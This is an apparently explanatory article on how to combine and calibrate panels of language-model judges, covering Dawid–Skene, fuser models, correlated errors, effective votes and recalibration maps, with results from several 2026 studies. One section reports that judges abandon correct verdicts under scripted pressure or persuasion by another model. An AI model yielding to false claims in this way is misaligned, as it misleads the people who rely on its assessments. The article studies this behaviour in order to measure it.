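If the agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%, the right side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and p₁ is 90%. The other two accuracies are 80% and 70%. The square root could also be −0.8, because three judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree at the same rates. Choosing the positive root requires assuming that the judges are mostly better than chance.

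The method also requires the judges' errors to be independent given the right answer, and it fails badly when they are not. Suppose judges 1 and 2 always give the same verdict and are right 70% of the time, while judge 3 is independent and right 90% of the time. Judge 3 then agrees with the others on 66% of items, and the equations estimate accuracy at 100% for judges 1 and 2 and 66% for judge 3. With enough data, Dawid–Skene reaches the same estimates, so it would treat the shared verdict of judges 1 and 2 as certain and give almost no weight to judge 3, the most accurate of the three.

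A second difficulty is that Dawid–Skene needs a lot of data. On a scale with K points, it estimates a K × K table for each judge (Ahn 2026, *AGORA*). For a five-point scale, the table has 25 entries, so 360 items provide about 14 ratings per entry on average, and fewer for rare scores. Ahn's method uses the order of the scale to describe each judge with only K numbers. One describes how strongly the judge's ratings respond to quality, and the other K − 1 describe where the judge places the boundaries between scores. On three benchmarks, this method had the highest correlation with human ratings among the methods for combining scores. With yes-or-no verdicts, Dawid–Skene needs only two numbers per judge, so the shortage of data is much less serious.

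Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tested how well different signals find the errors of a majority vote. These are the AUROCs on their three large test sets:

| Test set | Judges | Majority wrong | Vote share | Average probability | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 17 | 34% | 0.625 | 0.674 | 0.673 |
| HaluEval (hallucinations) | 6 | 19% | 0.667 | 0.728 | 0.674 |
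| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 17 | 23% | 0.744 | 0.787 | 0.730 |

The average probability did better than vote share on all three, presumably because it distinguishes a 4–2 vote among judges with low confidence from a 4–2 vote among judges with high confidence. Dawid–Skene gave a clear improvement only on Chatbot Arena.

The comparison may be unfair to Dawid–Skene. Ba and colleagues ranked items by the uncertainty of the Dawid–Skene estimate, but they looked for errors in the majority vote. If Dawid–Skene confidently gave a different label from a wrong majority, the item would have low uncertainty and count as a missed error.

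### A model that reads the verdicts and the reasons

All these rules discard the judges' explanations. In the council example, one judge might have quoted the sentence that gives $4 million, which should decide the answer regardless of the vote. Tian and colleagues therefore passed the question, both answers and every judge's choice, confidence and explanation to another model, which they call a fuser. Its prompt says to note the confidence scores but focus on the quality of the explanations. The fuser returns its own choice, a confidence from 0 to 100 and an explanation, so the combined confidence is again a number stated by a model.

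They tried 12 models as the fuser on the 350 JudgeBench pairs. The last column gives the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to each method's accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Brier score | Brier score, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.0% | 10.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 80.0% | 10.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Entropy-weighted vote | 81.7% | 8.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
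| Fuser: Qwen3-235B | 86.3% | 6.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Fuser: o3-mini | 84.9% | 8.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Fuser: GPT-4.1 | 80.0% | 14.9 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Fuser: DeepSeek-R1 | 68.6% | 21.4 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Fuser: GPT-4o | 49.7% | 44.1 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

The entropy-weighted vote beat the majority by only six pairs, which is too few to mean much in a set of this size. The advantage of the best fuser, Qwen3-235B, is more convincing. It overruled the majority 46 times and was right in 34 of those cases, which would be unlikely by chance even for the best of 12 models.

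Seven of the 12 fusers were less accurate than the simple majority vote, and one only matched it. GPT-4o overruled the majority 118 times and was wrong in 112 of those cases. A model's accuracy as a single judge poorly predicted its accuracy as a fuser, so a developer would need labelled examples to choose a fuser. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 76.9% of the pairs by itself but on only 68.6% after reading the other judges' explanations, while GPT-4.1-mini went from 55.7% to 83.1%.

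To two decimal places, no voting rule or fuser had a better Brier score than a constant forecast equal to its own accuracy. The best fuser made fewer mistakes than the vote, and its average confidence was closer to its accuracy, but these figures don't establish that its confidence was a better guide to which of its judgments were wrong. Ten calls to DeepSeek-R1 alone came close to the best fuser in accuracy (85.4%) and ECE (7.2 points), and had a better Brier score (0.108).

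### Averaging repeated scores

When a judge gives scores instead of verdicts, a developer can average several scores for the same response. If the scores vary at random from call to call, averaging k of them divides the standard deviation of that noise by √k. Averaging does not reduce a bias that affects every call.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested averaging a judge's scores on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, where the judge must find the best of four responses. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off, scored each response from 1 to 10. Accuracy was 71.7% with one score per response and 81.5% with the average of eight. About 70% of the improvement came with the first three scores.

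Much of this gain comes from breaking ties. Lail and Markham counted every tie for first place as an error, and ties fell from 20.4% of questions with one score to 4.5% with eight. If every tie had been between the correct response and one other, and a coin flip had decided it, accuracy would have been about 82% with one score and 84% with eight. Averaging would then have added about two points instead of ten.

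A tie was also a useful sign that a question needed more checking. When a single round of scores produced a clear winner, the judge was right 90% of the time. A developer could accept those verdicts and use the extra calls, or human review, for the fifth of questions that ended in a tie.

The spread of the eight scores only weakly predicted error, with an AUROC of about 0.60. A judge can repeat a biased score as consistently as a fair one.

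### Altered prompts and challenges

Repeating a question is a mild test of whether a judge's verdict is stable. A developer can test it harder by arguing with the judge or by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the two answers. The fraction of trials in which the verdict stays the same is then a measure of stability.

*Jagged Judges* applied both kinds of test to nine commercial models on 14 judging tasks, using mostly difficult items about safety, toxicity, political answers and AI-written text. Repeating the question, adding a random string to the prompt or swapping the order of two arguments changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Scripted challenges repeated over ten turns, such as a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, changed between 25% and 71% of verdicts. When another language model wrote new arguments in response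 to the judge, between 62% and 91% of verdicts changed.

The two kinds of test measure different things. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable model when nothing of substance changed, but ten turns of scripted pressure reversed 44% of its verdicts.

A developer shouldn't adopt the verdict a judge gives after a challenge, because between 56% and 63% of the changes under scripted challenges moved away from the correct label, as did 70% of those caused by the persuading model. But a change can still be a sign that the first verdict was wrong. Suppose a judge's first verdicts are right 75% of the time and 60% of its changes are for the worse. Of every 100 changes, 60 come from the three quarters of verdicts that were right and 40 from the quarter that were wrong, so a wrong verdict is twice as likely to change as a right one. If the first verdicts were right only 60% of the time, right and wrong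 verdicts would be equally likely to change, and a change would not help identify errors.

Challenges over ten turns take a lot of compute, and a panel vote can partly replace them. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the majority among the nine models was the best predictor of which verdicts would change under pressure, with an average rank correlation of 0.59 in absolute value. The correlation was 0.42 for stability under repetition and 0.37 for stability under reordering. These figures show how well each measure predicts whether a verdict will last, not whether it is right.

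Ba and colleagues tested how well a single risk score predicts a panel's errors. The score combines three signals: the uncertainty of the panel's average probability, the mismatch between each judge's answer and what the other judges' answers predict, and, on the sets where they had the data, the change in probabilities when they swapped the answers or altered the rubric. On Chatbot Arena, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.674 for the average probability and 0.625 for vote share. Among the half of verdicts with the lowest risk, 19.5% were wrong, compared with 25.2% when selecting half by vote share.

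The gain is modest, and the score only ranks items and is not a probability. But altering the prompts can expose errors that vote counts cannot. On one Chatbot Arena comparison, every judge chose A, although the human label was B. Sensitivity to answer order was at the top of the range, which put the item among the riskiest in the set.

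## Why agreement among judges can overstate confidence

The five independent judges described earlier, each wrong on 30% of items, would all be wrong together on only about one item in 400 (0.3⁵ = 0.24%). Real panels are unanimously wrong much more often, because different models tend to fail on the same items.

### The effective number of votes

To measure how far two judges fail together, write a 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each item it gets right, then correlate the two lists. With e₁ and e₂ for the judges' error rates, the correlation is:

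φ = (P(both wrong) − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂))

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30% of items. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9% of items, and the correlation between their errors, φ, is zero. If both are wrong on 17% of items, φ is (0.17 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.38.

Correlation makes the average of several votes noisier. If each vote has variance σ² and each pair has correlation φ, the average of k votes has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

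n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* takes this formula from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. The nine judges in that study had an average φ of 0.391, so they were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At the same φ, five judges are worth 1.95 votes, eighteen are worth 2.35 and a hundred are worth 2.52. As more judges are added, the total approaches a limit of 1/φ, or 2.56.

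The name is slightly misleading because the formula describes the noise in the average vote, not the accuracy of the majority. Nine judges worth 2.18 votes can be more or less accurate than two independent judges, depending on how their errors overlap.

### Nine judges from seven model families

The judges were models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main experiment, they classified 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI data set by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer was the reference label.

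The table gives the results for the 889 pairs on which the judges used at most two of the three labels. The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own pattern of errors but voted independently.

| Split | Pairs | Vote share | Majority was right | If judges were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 1.00 | 90.9% | 99.99% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 0.89 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 0.78 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
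| 6–3 | 144 | 0.67 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 0.56 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the rest. The results for all the splits imply that vote share had an ECE of about 0.09 and an AUROC of about 0.72. So a developer who read vote share as a probability would have been too confident by about 9 percentage points, and one who used a formula that assumes independence by about 22.

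Those 22 points are the difference between the panel's 72.0% accuracy and the 94% that the simulation predicted. The comparison goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be correct as the number of voters grows, provided each voter is right more than half the time and votes independently. To allow for some items being harder than others, the simulation used separate error rates for pairs with low, medium and high human disagreement. This explained only 7% of the shortfall. Shared difficulty could account for more, because human disagreement is a rough guide to what models find hard.

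The panel barely matched its best member, Qwen3-32B, which was right on 71.8% of pairs. On three other data sets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But a developer needs labels to find out which member is best. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI pairs, so without labels the panel was still a better choice than a judge picked at random.

Choosing judges from different companies reduced the correlation only slightly. The average φ was 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a φ of 0.60 and were together worth 1.25 independent votes, while Gemini and Llama 4 Scout had a φ of 0.16 and were worth 1.72. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family lowered the panel's value to 1.93 votes, because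 the best judges failed on the same hard items.

Changing the voting rule also did little to improve accuracy. Weighting the judges by measured accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%, and the Dawid–Skene method lowered it to 70.7%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised φ to 0.46.

### Whether disputed labels explain the correlation

One objection is that many of these items have no clear answer. Suppose 55 annotators call a pair neutral, 45 call it a contradiction, and all nine judges answer "contradiction". The analysis then counts nine errors, although nearly half the annotators agree with the judges. Such disputed items were common, since at least 80 of the 100 annotators chose the same label for only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the most disputed third.

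Disputed labels cannot be the whole explanation. On the 179 clearer pairs, the nine judges were worth 2.67 votes, more than 2.18 but far below nine. On 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the reference is a fixed answer and the panel was right 92.7% of the time, they were worth 1.99.

Wrong labels may have lowered the RewardBench figure, however, because when all nine judges are right about a mislabeled item, they are all scored as wrong. Suppose nine independent judges are each right 92% of the time but 2% of the labels are wrong. The measured φ would be 0.16, and the nine judges would seem to be worth only four independent votes. Anyone who calculates φ for an accurate panel should check the labels on the items that every judge got wrong.

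*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also compares the judges with people. Ten human annotators were worth 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 votes on the three language-inference sets, about twice as many as the models. The paper simulated these annotators by drawing ten labels for each item from the pool of 100. More importantly, the reference label is the most common human answer. If most people share a misconception about an item, the analysis counts it as correct. The comparison therefore can't detect errors that most people share, and a fair test of people would need a reference that doesn't depend on human opinion.

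### Votes on which web page won

Website experiments provide such a reference. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and counts how many in each group buy or sign up. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, had Gemini 3 Flash predict the winners of 330 past tests from screenshots. The model voted at least 16 times on each test, seeing the pages in both orders.

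The correlation between votes on the same test was between 0.34 and 0.51, depending on the model and prompt, which makes 16 votes worth between 1.9 and 2.6 independent votes. φ, by contrast, is a correlation between errors. Vote correlation would be misleading on an easy task, because judges that are always right also always agree. That is less of a concern here, because the votes had little relation to the results. Dooskin measures agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with a larger Gemini model at a κ of 0.74, and with itself under a different prompt at 0.88. Each of these judges agreed with the real winners at a κ of only about 0.2.

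Dooskin then let the judge abstain when its votes were divided. Almost half of the recorded winners came from tests without statistically significant results, so the last column, with 95% intervals, uses only the significant tests.

| Votes needed for a prediction | Tests predicted | κ, all tests | κ, significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| any majority | 100% | 0.14 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| at least 80% | 49% | 0.29 | 0.31 (0.03 to 0.56) |
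| at least 90% | 38% | 0.30 | 0.27 (−0.05 to 0.56) |
| all | 25% | 0.27 | 0.17 (−0.15 to 0.49) |

Abstaining on the most divided half seems to have helped, but requiring still more agreement did not. Even the result at 80% is tentative, because Dooskin examined four thresholds and only this one gave an interval that excludes zero.

A follow-up used 109 tests that Dooskin had kept out of the calibration runs, although the judge had already scored about 103 of them once under different settings. It produced 33 unanimous predictions, and 25 were right (76%, κ = −0.10). Always choosing the new version of the page would have scored 94%. Dooskin had calculated in advance that confirming the effect would take about 140 unanimous predictions, so the result is inconclusive. The predictions were consistent across runs, however, as an earlier run had covered 31 of the 33 tests and made the same prediction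 on all 31.

Fifteen people who run such tests for a living then predicted 50 results. They were right 48.5% of the time, yet agreed with one another at a κ of 0.53, which made the fifteen worth about 1.8 votes. So shared error is not peculiar to language models. Experts who have learned the same rules of thumb can also agree and be wrong. (Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells these predictions, but most of the findings are unflattering to the product.)

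### Models that nearly always agree with themselves

Agreement among repeated answers from one model has the same weakness. In the main experiment of *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 people on a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question they ran. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

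Agreement correlated positively with the majority being right for every model and prompt, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. Agreement is probably a better predictor on AIME because wrong answers scatter, as they did on the school mathematics questions above. A judge that answers "yes" or "no" is closer to the GPQA case.

The largest model, GPT-4.1, was the worst calibrated on GPQA, with an ECE of 0.41. At least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so high agreement made an error only slightly less likely. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, it reached that level of agreement in 59% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 28% of them, compared with 42% overall.

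Newer and more accurate models show a milder form of the problem. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from financial exams and reports, along with reworded versions of each. Despite the title, the models were answering questions, not judging. They got 8.7% of the answers wrong overall. The error rate was 5.8% for answers with a consistency of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 34% for the rest. But about 90% of the answers were in the consistent group, so it still contained 60% of all the errors.

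A stricter threshold would have left most of the consistent errors in place, because in 78% of them the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. The two models also made consistent errors on the same items 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. That figure does not adjust for question difficulty, so it overstates how much the models have in common beyond finding the same questions hard.

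Overconfidence is worst when a formula multiplies such answers as if they were independent. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, combined nine small models' answers to 1,560 benchmark questions, using a relative of the Dawid–Skene method without labels. The combined answers were right 76.9% of the time, about two points better than the best single model, but their average confidence was 99.1% and their ECE was 0.223.

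Agreement among judges can overstate confidence partly because judges share errors. Rozza and colleagues found that the models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent. The formula also counts the eight answers sampled from each model as eight separate pieces of evidence. If a model that is right 70% of the time gives the same answer eight times on a two-way question, the odds become (0.7/0.3)⁸, or about 880 to 1, so the formula gives 99.9% confidence even though all eight answers came from one model. For given reliabilities, this repetition scales every candidate's score equally, so it inflates confidence without changing which answer wins. Modeling the shared errors slightly lowered accuracy, and Rozza and colleagues advise recalibrating the confidence before using it.

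### A panel whose unanimous labels were nearly always right

The most favorable evidence for unanimity comes from *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents behave when a task becomes risky. Five judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google labelled how far an agent had recognised a risk, what kind of action it took, and whether the action was safe. On the 226 items where one label was most common, that label matched the human reference 76.5% of the time. On the 86 items where all five judges agreed, their label matched 84 times, or 97.7%.

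The reference labels are fairly strong. Three people labelled each item without seeing the judges' labels, and reviewers then settled the remaining cases. However, Shang and colleagues dropped eight of the original 251 items because the scenario was ambiguous or more than one label was defensible, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* recorded many shared errors on items of this kind. Shang and colleagues also chose the sample to include unanimous, divided and tied votes, so the 76.5% is not the accuracy to expect on ordinary items. This sampling has less effect on the figure for unanimous labels alone.

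With 86 items, the 95% interval for that figure is about 92% to 99%. The interval for the nine judges' unanimous verdicts is about 87% to 94%, so the two results may differ less than they seem to.

When the judges assessed whether an action was safe, their prompt also included a written explanation of the risk in that scenario. Five judges are less likely to share a misunderstanding when they have been told what to look for. On this question, unanimous labels were right 37 times out of 38, but labels with only majority support were right 29 times out of 46, or 63%, which is almost exactly the accuracy of the nine judges when they disagreed.

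### Searching for errors behind a unanimous vote

Vote counts cannot separate right unanimous verdicts from wrong ones, but other information about the same judgments might. Ba and colleagues try to use this information in a risk score called SCUR. They fit a statistical model to the judges' token probabilities. One parameter per item represents how strongly the panel prefers answer A, and other parameters represent each judge's habits. For a new item, the model predicts each judge's probability from the other judges' responses. It supplies the three signals described earlier: uncertainty, mismatch between judges, and sensitivity to altered prompts.

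Ba and colleagues convert each signal to a percentile among unlabelled items, z, and combine the three:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

One extreme signal is enough to produce a high risk score. For the unanimous error on Chatbot Arena described above, the first two percentiles were only 0.65 and 0.48, but sensitivity was close to 1 and the risk score was 0.97.

The most demanding test compared only items with identical votes, in which the same judges had chosen the same answers. Vote share has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in that test. Some errors behind identical votes are still detectable, with AUROCs of 0.610 for the panel's average probability, 0.621 for the judges' average individual confidence, and 0.693 for SCUR.

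The gain was smaller in ordinary use. Averaged over five test sets, SCUR had an AUROC of 0.702, compared with 0.673 for the panel's average probability. When a developer accepts the half of verdicts with the lowest risk, 14.7% of them are wrong with SCUR and 17.4% with the average probability. SCUR raised AUROC by less than 0.01 on the two sets without altered prompts, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from the extra judgments under changed conditions. The two smallest sets required 30 of these extra judgments per item.

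Ba and colleagues acknowledge that SCUR also misses errors when every judge strongly prefers the same wrong answer and changing the prompt makes no difference, because all three signals are then low. The results on the financial questions suggest that such errors are common, since most of the consistent wrong answers to those questions did not change under any rewording.

### When agreement is evidence

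Agreement is evidence to the extent that it is more common among right verdicts than among wrong ones. Dividing one rate by the other gives the factor by which agreement multiplies the odds of being right. The counts and percentages in these studies imply the following factors:

| Study | High agreement | Among right answers | Among wrong answers | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | five judges unanimous | 49% | 4% | 13 |
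| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | nine judges unanimous | 40% | 10% | 3.9 |
| *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 mini with reasoning, GPQA | at least 80% of 50 answers | 73% | 39% | 1.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | consistency of at least 0.8 | 93% | 60% | 1.5 |
| *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1, GPQA | at least 80% of 50 answers | 83% | 71% | 1.2 |

For the nine judges, the odds that the majority was right were 720 to 280, or 2.6 to 1. When the judges were unanimous, the odds rose to 10 to 1, the 90.9% in the earlier table. The factor of 13 is very uncertain because it is based on only two wrong unanimous labels and on a sample chosen partly by agreement.

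The two panels of different models have higher factors than the three cases of a model agreeing with itself. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but a plausible reason is that a model that repeats its answers to most questions will also repeat most of its errors.

Adding judges with the same weaknesses can make unanimity less trustworthy. Suppose all judges share a misconception on 10% of items, and on the other 90% each judge is right 80% of the time, independently of the others.

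| Judges | Majority is right | Verdict is unanimous | Unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 100% | 72% |
| 3 | 81% | 57% | 81% |
| 5 | 85% | 40% | 75% |
| 9 | 88% | 22% | 55% |

The majority's accuracy improves as judges are added but can never pass 90%, because more votes can't correct a misconception that the judges share. Unanimous verdicts become less accurate beyond three judges. Nine independent judges rarely all agree, but the misconception produces a unanimous error every time, so it accounts for a growing share of the unanimous verdicts. In practice the effect is weaker, because easy items also produce many correct unanimous verdicts.

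In this example φ is 0.29 and the effective number of votes is 2.7 for the nine judges. The majority of three independent judges, each right 72% of the time, would be right 81% of the time, but the majority of these nine is more accurate than that. A developer should therefore use the effective number of votes to decide whether another judge would add much, and measure the majority's accuracy separately.

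*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that 200 to 300 labelled items were enough for a stable estimate of the number of effective votes. Its best group of five judges had 2.17 effective votes, almost as many as all nine. Halving φ from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the nine judges' effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5, but adding more judges with φ still at 0.39 could not raise the number above 2.6.

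## Recalibrating an ensemble with labelled examples

A vote share can be far from the panel's accuracy, and the votes alone don't reveal how far. A developer with labelled examples can measure the accuracy behind each kind of vote and report that instead. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the whole panel on items with reference labels, using the same models, prompts and settings as in the finished system.
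2. Divide the items at random into a fitting set and a test set. Items that share a source, such as two summaries of one article or the same pair of answers in both orders, must go into the same set.
3. On the fitting set, fit a map from the votes to the probability that the verdict is right.
4. Freeze the map, apply it to the test set, and measure ECE there.

Suppose five judges have checked 800 summaries, and the developer uses half of them for fitting.

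| Split | Vote share | Fitting set: right | Value in the map | Test set: right | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.00 | 182 of 200 | 0.91 | 178 of 200 | 0.89 |
| 4–1 | 0.80 | 90 of 120 | 0.75 | 95 of 125 | 0.76 |
| 3–2 | 0.60 | 48 of 80 | 0.60 | 42 of 75 | 0.56 |

On the test set, the vote share has an ECE of 0.075 and the map has an ECE of 0.021, which is no more than chance would produce for a perfectly calibrated panel. The map's ECE on the fitting set is exactly zero, but it would be zero even if the judges had voted at random, because each value in the map is the accuracy of those same verdicts. A developer who tries several maps and keeps the one with the best test result will also tend to underestimate its ECE, though by less, and needs a third set of items for choosing the map.

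The estimate of 0.91 has a 95% interval of about 0.86 to 0.94 when it is based on 200 unanimous verdicts. Narrowing that to plus or minus three percentage points would take about 350 unanimous verdicts, or 700 labelled items if half the votes are unanimous.

### Three kinds of map

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. With the vote margin m (5, 3 or 1 in the example) as the input, the recalibrated confidence q is:

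q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·m + b)))

The best fit to the fitting set has a = 0.47 and b = −0.16, which gives 0.90, 0.78 and 0.58. For five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, a would be 0.85 and b would be zero. The lower slope means each extra vote for the majority is weaker evidence here than it would be from such judges.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. It maps each confidence level to its observed accuracy, so in the example it reproduces the map column. When a level has lower accuracy than the one below it, isotonic regression merges the two. If the 4–1 majorities had been right only 69 times out of 120 (0.575), below the 0.60 of the 3–2 majorities, both levels would get their combined accuracy of 117/200, or 0.585. This flexibility is risky with many distinct confidence values and few labels, because the map follows chance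 variation.

Beta calibration has three parameters and usually takes the probability p that a claim is true:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·ln p + b·ln(1 − p) + c)))

Setting a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0 leaves p unchanged, and b = −a gives Platt scaling of the log-odds. When the two slopes differ in magnitude, the map can correct "yes" and "no" verdicts by different amounts. For example, a = 1, b = −0.5 and c = 0 lowers a probability of 0.90 to 0.74, but lowers 0.10 only to 0.095.

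Each of these maps gives the same output to every item with the same vote count, so it can't separate right 5–0 verdicts from wrong ones. If all three splits in the example had been right 80% of the time, the correct map would return 0.80 for every summary, like the constant-confidence judge. To discriminate better, a map needs more information than the count, such as how each judge voted.

### Li's case for keeping weak judges

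Li gives the map that information and asks whether a developer should first discard the less accurate judges. The experiments use four sets of response pairs: JudgeBench with 38 judges, LLMBar with 53, RewardBench with 104 and RewardBench 2 with 174. Many of the judges are reward models, which score a response with a number instead of writing a verdict.

Li split each set into one half for fitting and one for testing, and repeated the split 100 times. A judge that was right on c of n fitting pairs got a weight of ln((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)), and beta calibration then adjusted the combined probability. The alternative kept only the five judges that were most accurate on the fitting half. The table gives the log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer). Like the Brier score, log loss is strictly proper, and lower is better.

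| Benchmark | All judges | Best five |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 0.012 | 0.014 |

After beta calibration, the full panel of 38 judges did better than the best five on all four benchmarks. Before calibration, the best five did better on JudgeBench, with a log loss of 0.59 compared with 1.22 for the full panel.

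Li supports the result with a theorem. Let S be a panel and T a larger panel that contains it. An ideal predictor knows the exact probability of each label for every combination of votes. The ideal predictor for T never has a worse expected Brier score or log loss than the one for S, because it could always ignore the extra votes. For the Brier score, the proof splits the uncertainty that remains after seeing the votes of S:

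Var(Y | S) = E[Var(Y | T) | S] + Var(E[Y | T] | S)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains after also seeing T. The second term can't be negative, so seeing more votes can't increase the expected uncertainty.

Adding a weak judge can lower an ensemble's Brier score. For example, a judge that is right 80% of the time and always states 0.80 has a Brier score of 0.160. Adding an independent judge that is right 60% of the time never changes the verdict, but the first judge is right 86% of the time when the two agree and 73% when they disagree. Using those two probabilities instead of 0.80 lowers the Brier score to 0.156.

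Li states the theorem for judges with independent errors, but the proof doesn't use independence. The assumptions that matter in practice are that the predictor knows the exact probabilities, which would take unlimited labels, and that new items come from the same population. With limited labels, a larger panel can do worse than a smaller one.

### Why the log losses are suspiciously low

A log loss of 0.016 corresponds to a typical probability of 98% for the right answer, yet the combined votes on JudgeBench were right only 74% of the time before calibration. Li also reports that beta calibration raised the accuracy of a plain majority vote on JudgeBench from 70% to 100%. A calibration map that uses only the vote share can't produce that gain if each of the two labels is correct about half the time, because some pairs with the same vote share would then have opposite labels.

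It is easy, however, if the data code the right answer as 1 for every pair, because the map then only has to return a number near 1. Li doesn't report the balance of the two classes, so this coding is an inference, but other results fit it. On the third of JudgeBench pairs where the judges agreed least, calibration cut log loss from 3.47 to 0.038, which is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the right answer from 3% to 96%. Isotonic regression reached 0.001, the lowest loss the software allowed, on all four benchmarks. Li attributes this to memorising the fitting set, but memorising one half of the pairs would not produce near-perfect results on the other half.

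If the labels were all 1, forecasting 0.999 for every pair without using any judges would have beaten every panel in the table. The experiments would then be no evidence that weak judges improve calibration, though the theorem would still hold. One could settle the question by swapping the two answers in a random half of the pairs, along with their labels and votes, and then refitting.

### How many labels a panel needs

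Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, included every pair in both orders, which balanced the two classes. With seven judges and simple maps, they report log losses of 0.557 on LLMBar and 0.101 on RewardBench, compared with Li's 0.012 and 0.006. The panels differ, so label coding may not explain the whole gap, but 0.557 is much more plausible than 0.012 for LLMBar, where the recalibrated panel was right 72% of the time.

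Their main question is how detailed the map should be. The most detailed option is a table with one entry for every pattern of votes. If each judge can answer "A", "B" or "tie", one judge has three patterns and seven judges have 3⁷ = 2,187. For a pattern z that occurs N_z times in the fitting set, the entry is:

g(z) = (sum of the labels + 0.5 × overall average) / (N_z + 0.5)

If the overall average is 0.5, a pattern that occurred three times, always with label 1, gets 3.25/3.5 = 0.93, which is high for only three examples. A pattern that never occurred gets the overall average, whatever the votes were.

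The simpler options include the average vote and a weighted sum with one weight per judge. They can't represent every way in which votes might combine, but they need far fewer labels. Zhu and colleagues compared the two approaches on four data sets with between 20 and 800 fitting examples. The simpler maps had the lower squared error in 16 of the 20 comparisons, 11 of them clearly, and the pattern table never had a clear advantage. These are the Brier scores on the three pairwise sets, where always stating 0.5 would score 0.25:

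| Data set | Fitting examples | Simpler map | Pattern table |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 20 | 0.221 | 0.225 |
| LLMBar | 100 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| LLMBar | 300 | 0.183 | 0.204 |
| RewardBench | 50 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| RewardBench | 800 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| Arena100K (human preferences) | 50 | 0.237 | 0.238 |
| Arena100K (human preferences) | 400 | 0.232 | 0.231 |

On RewardBench, 50 labelled examples were enough, but on LLMBar the simpler map was still improving at 300. On Arena100K, neither approach got far below 0.25, however many labels it used, because these judges' votes carry little information about which answer a particular user preferred.

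The counts in the table leave out another 200 labelled examples on LLMBar and 600 on RewardBench, separate from the test set, which Zhu and colleagues used to rank the judges and choose a map. The counts also include each pair twice, so 300 examples required only about 150 human decisions.

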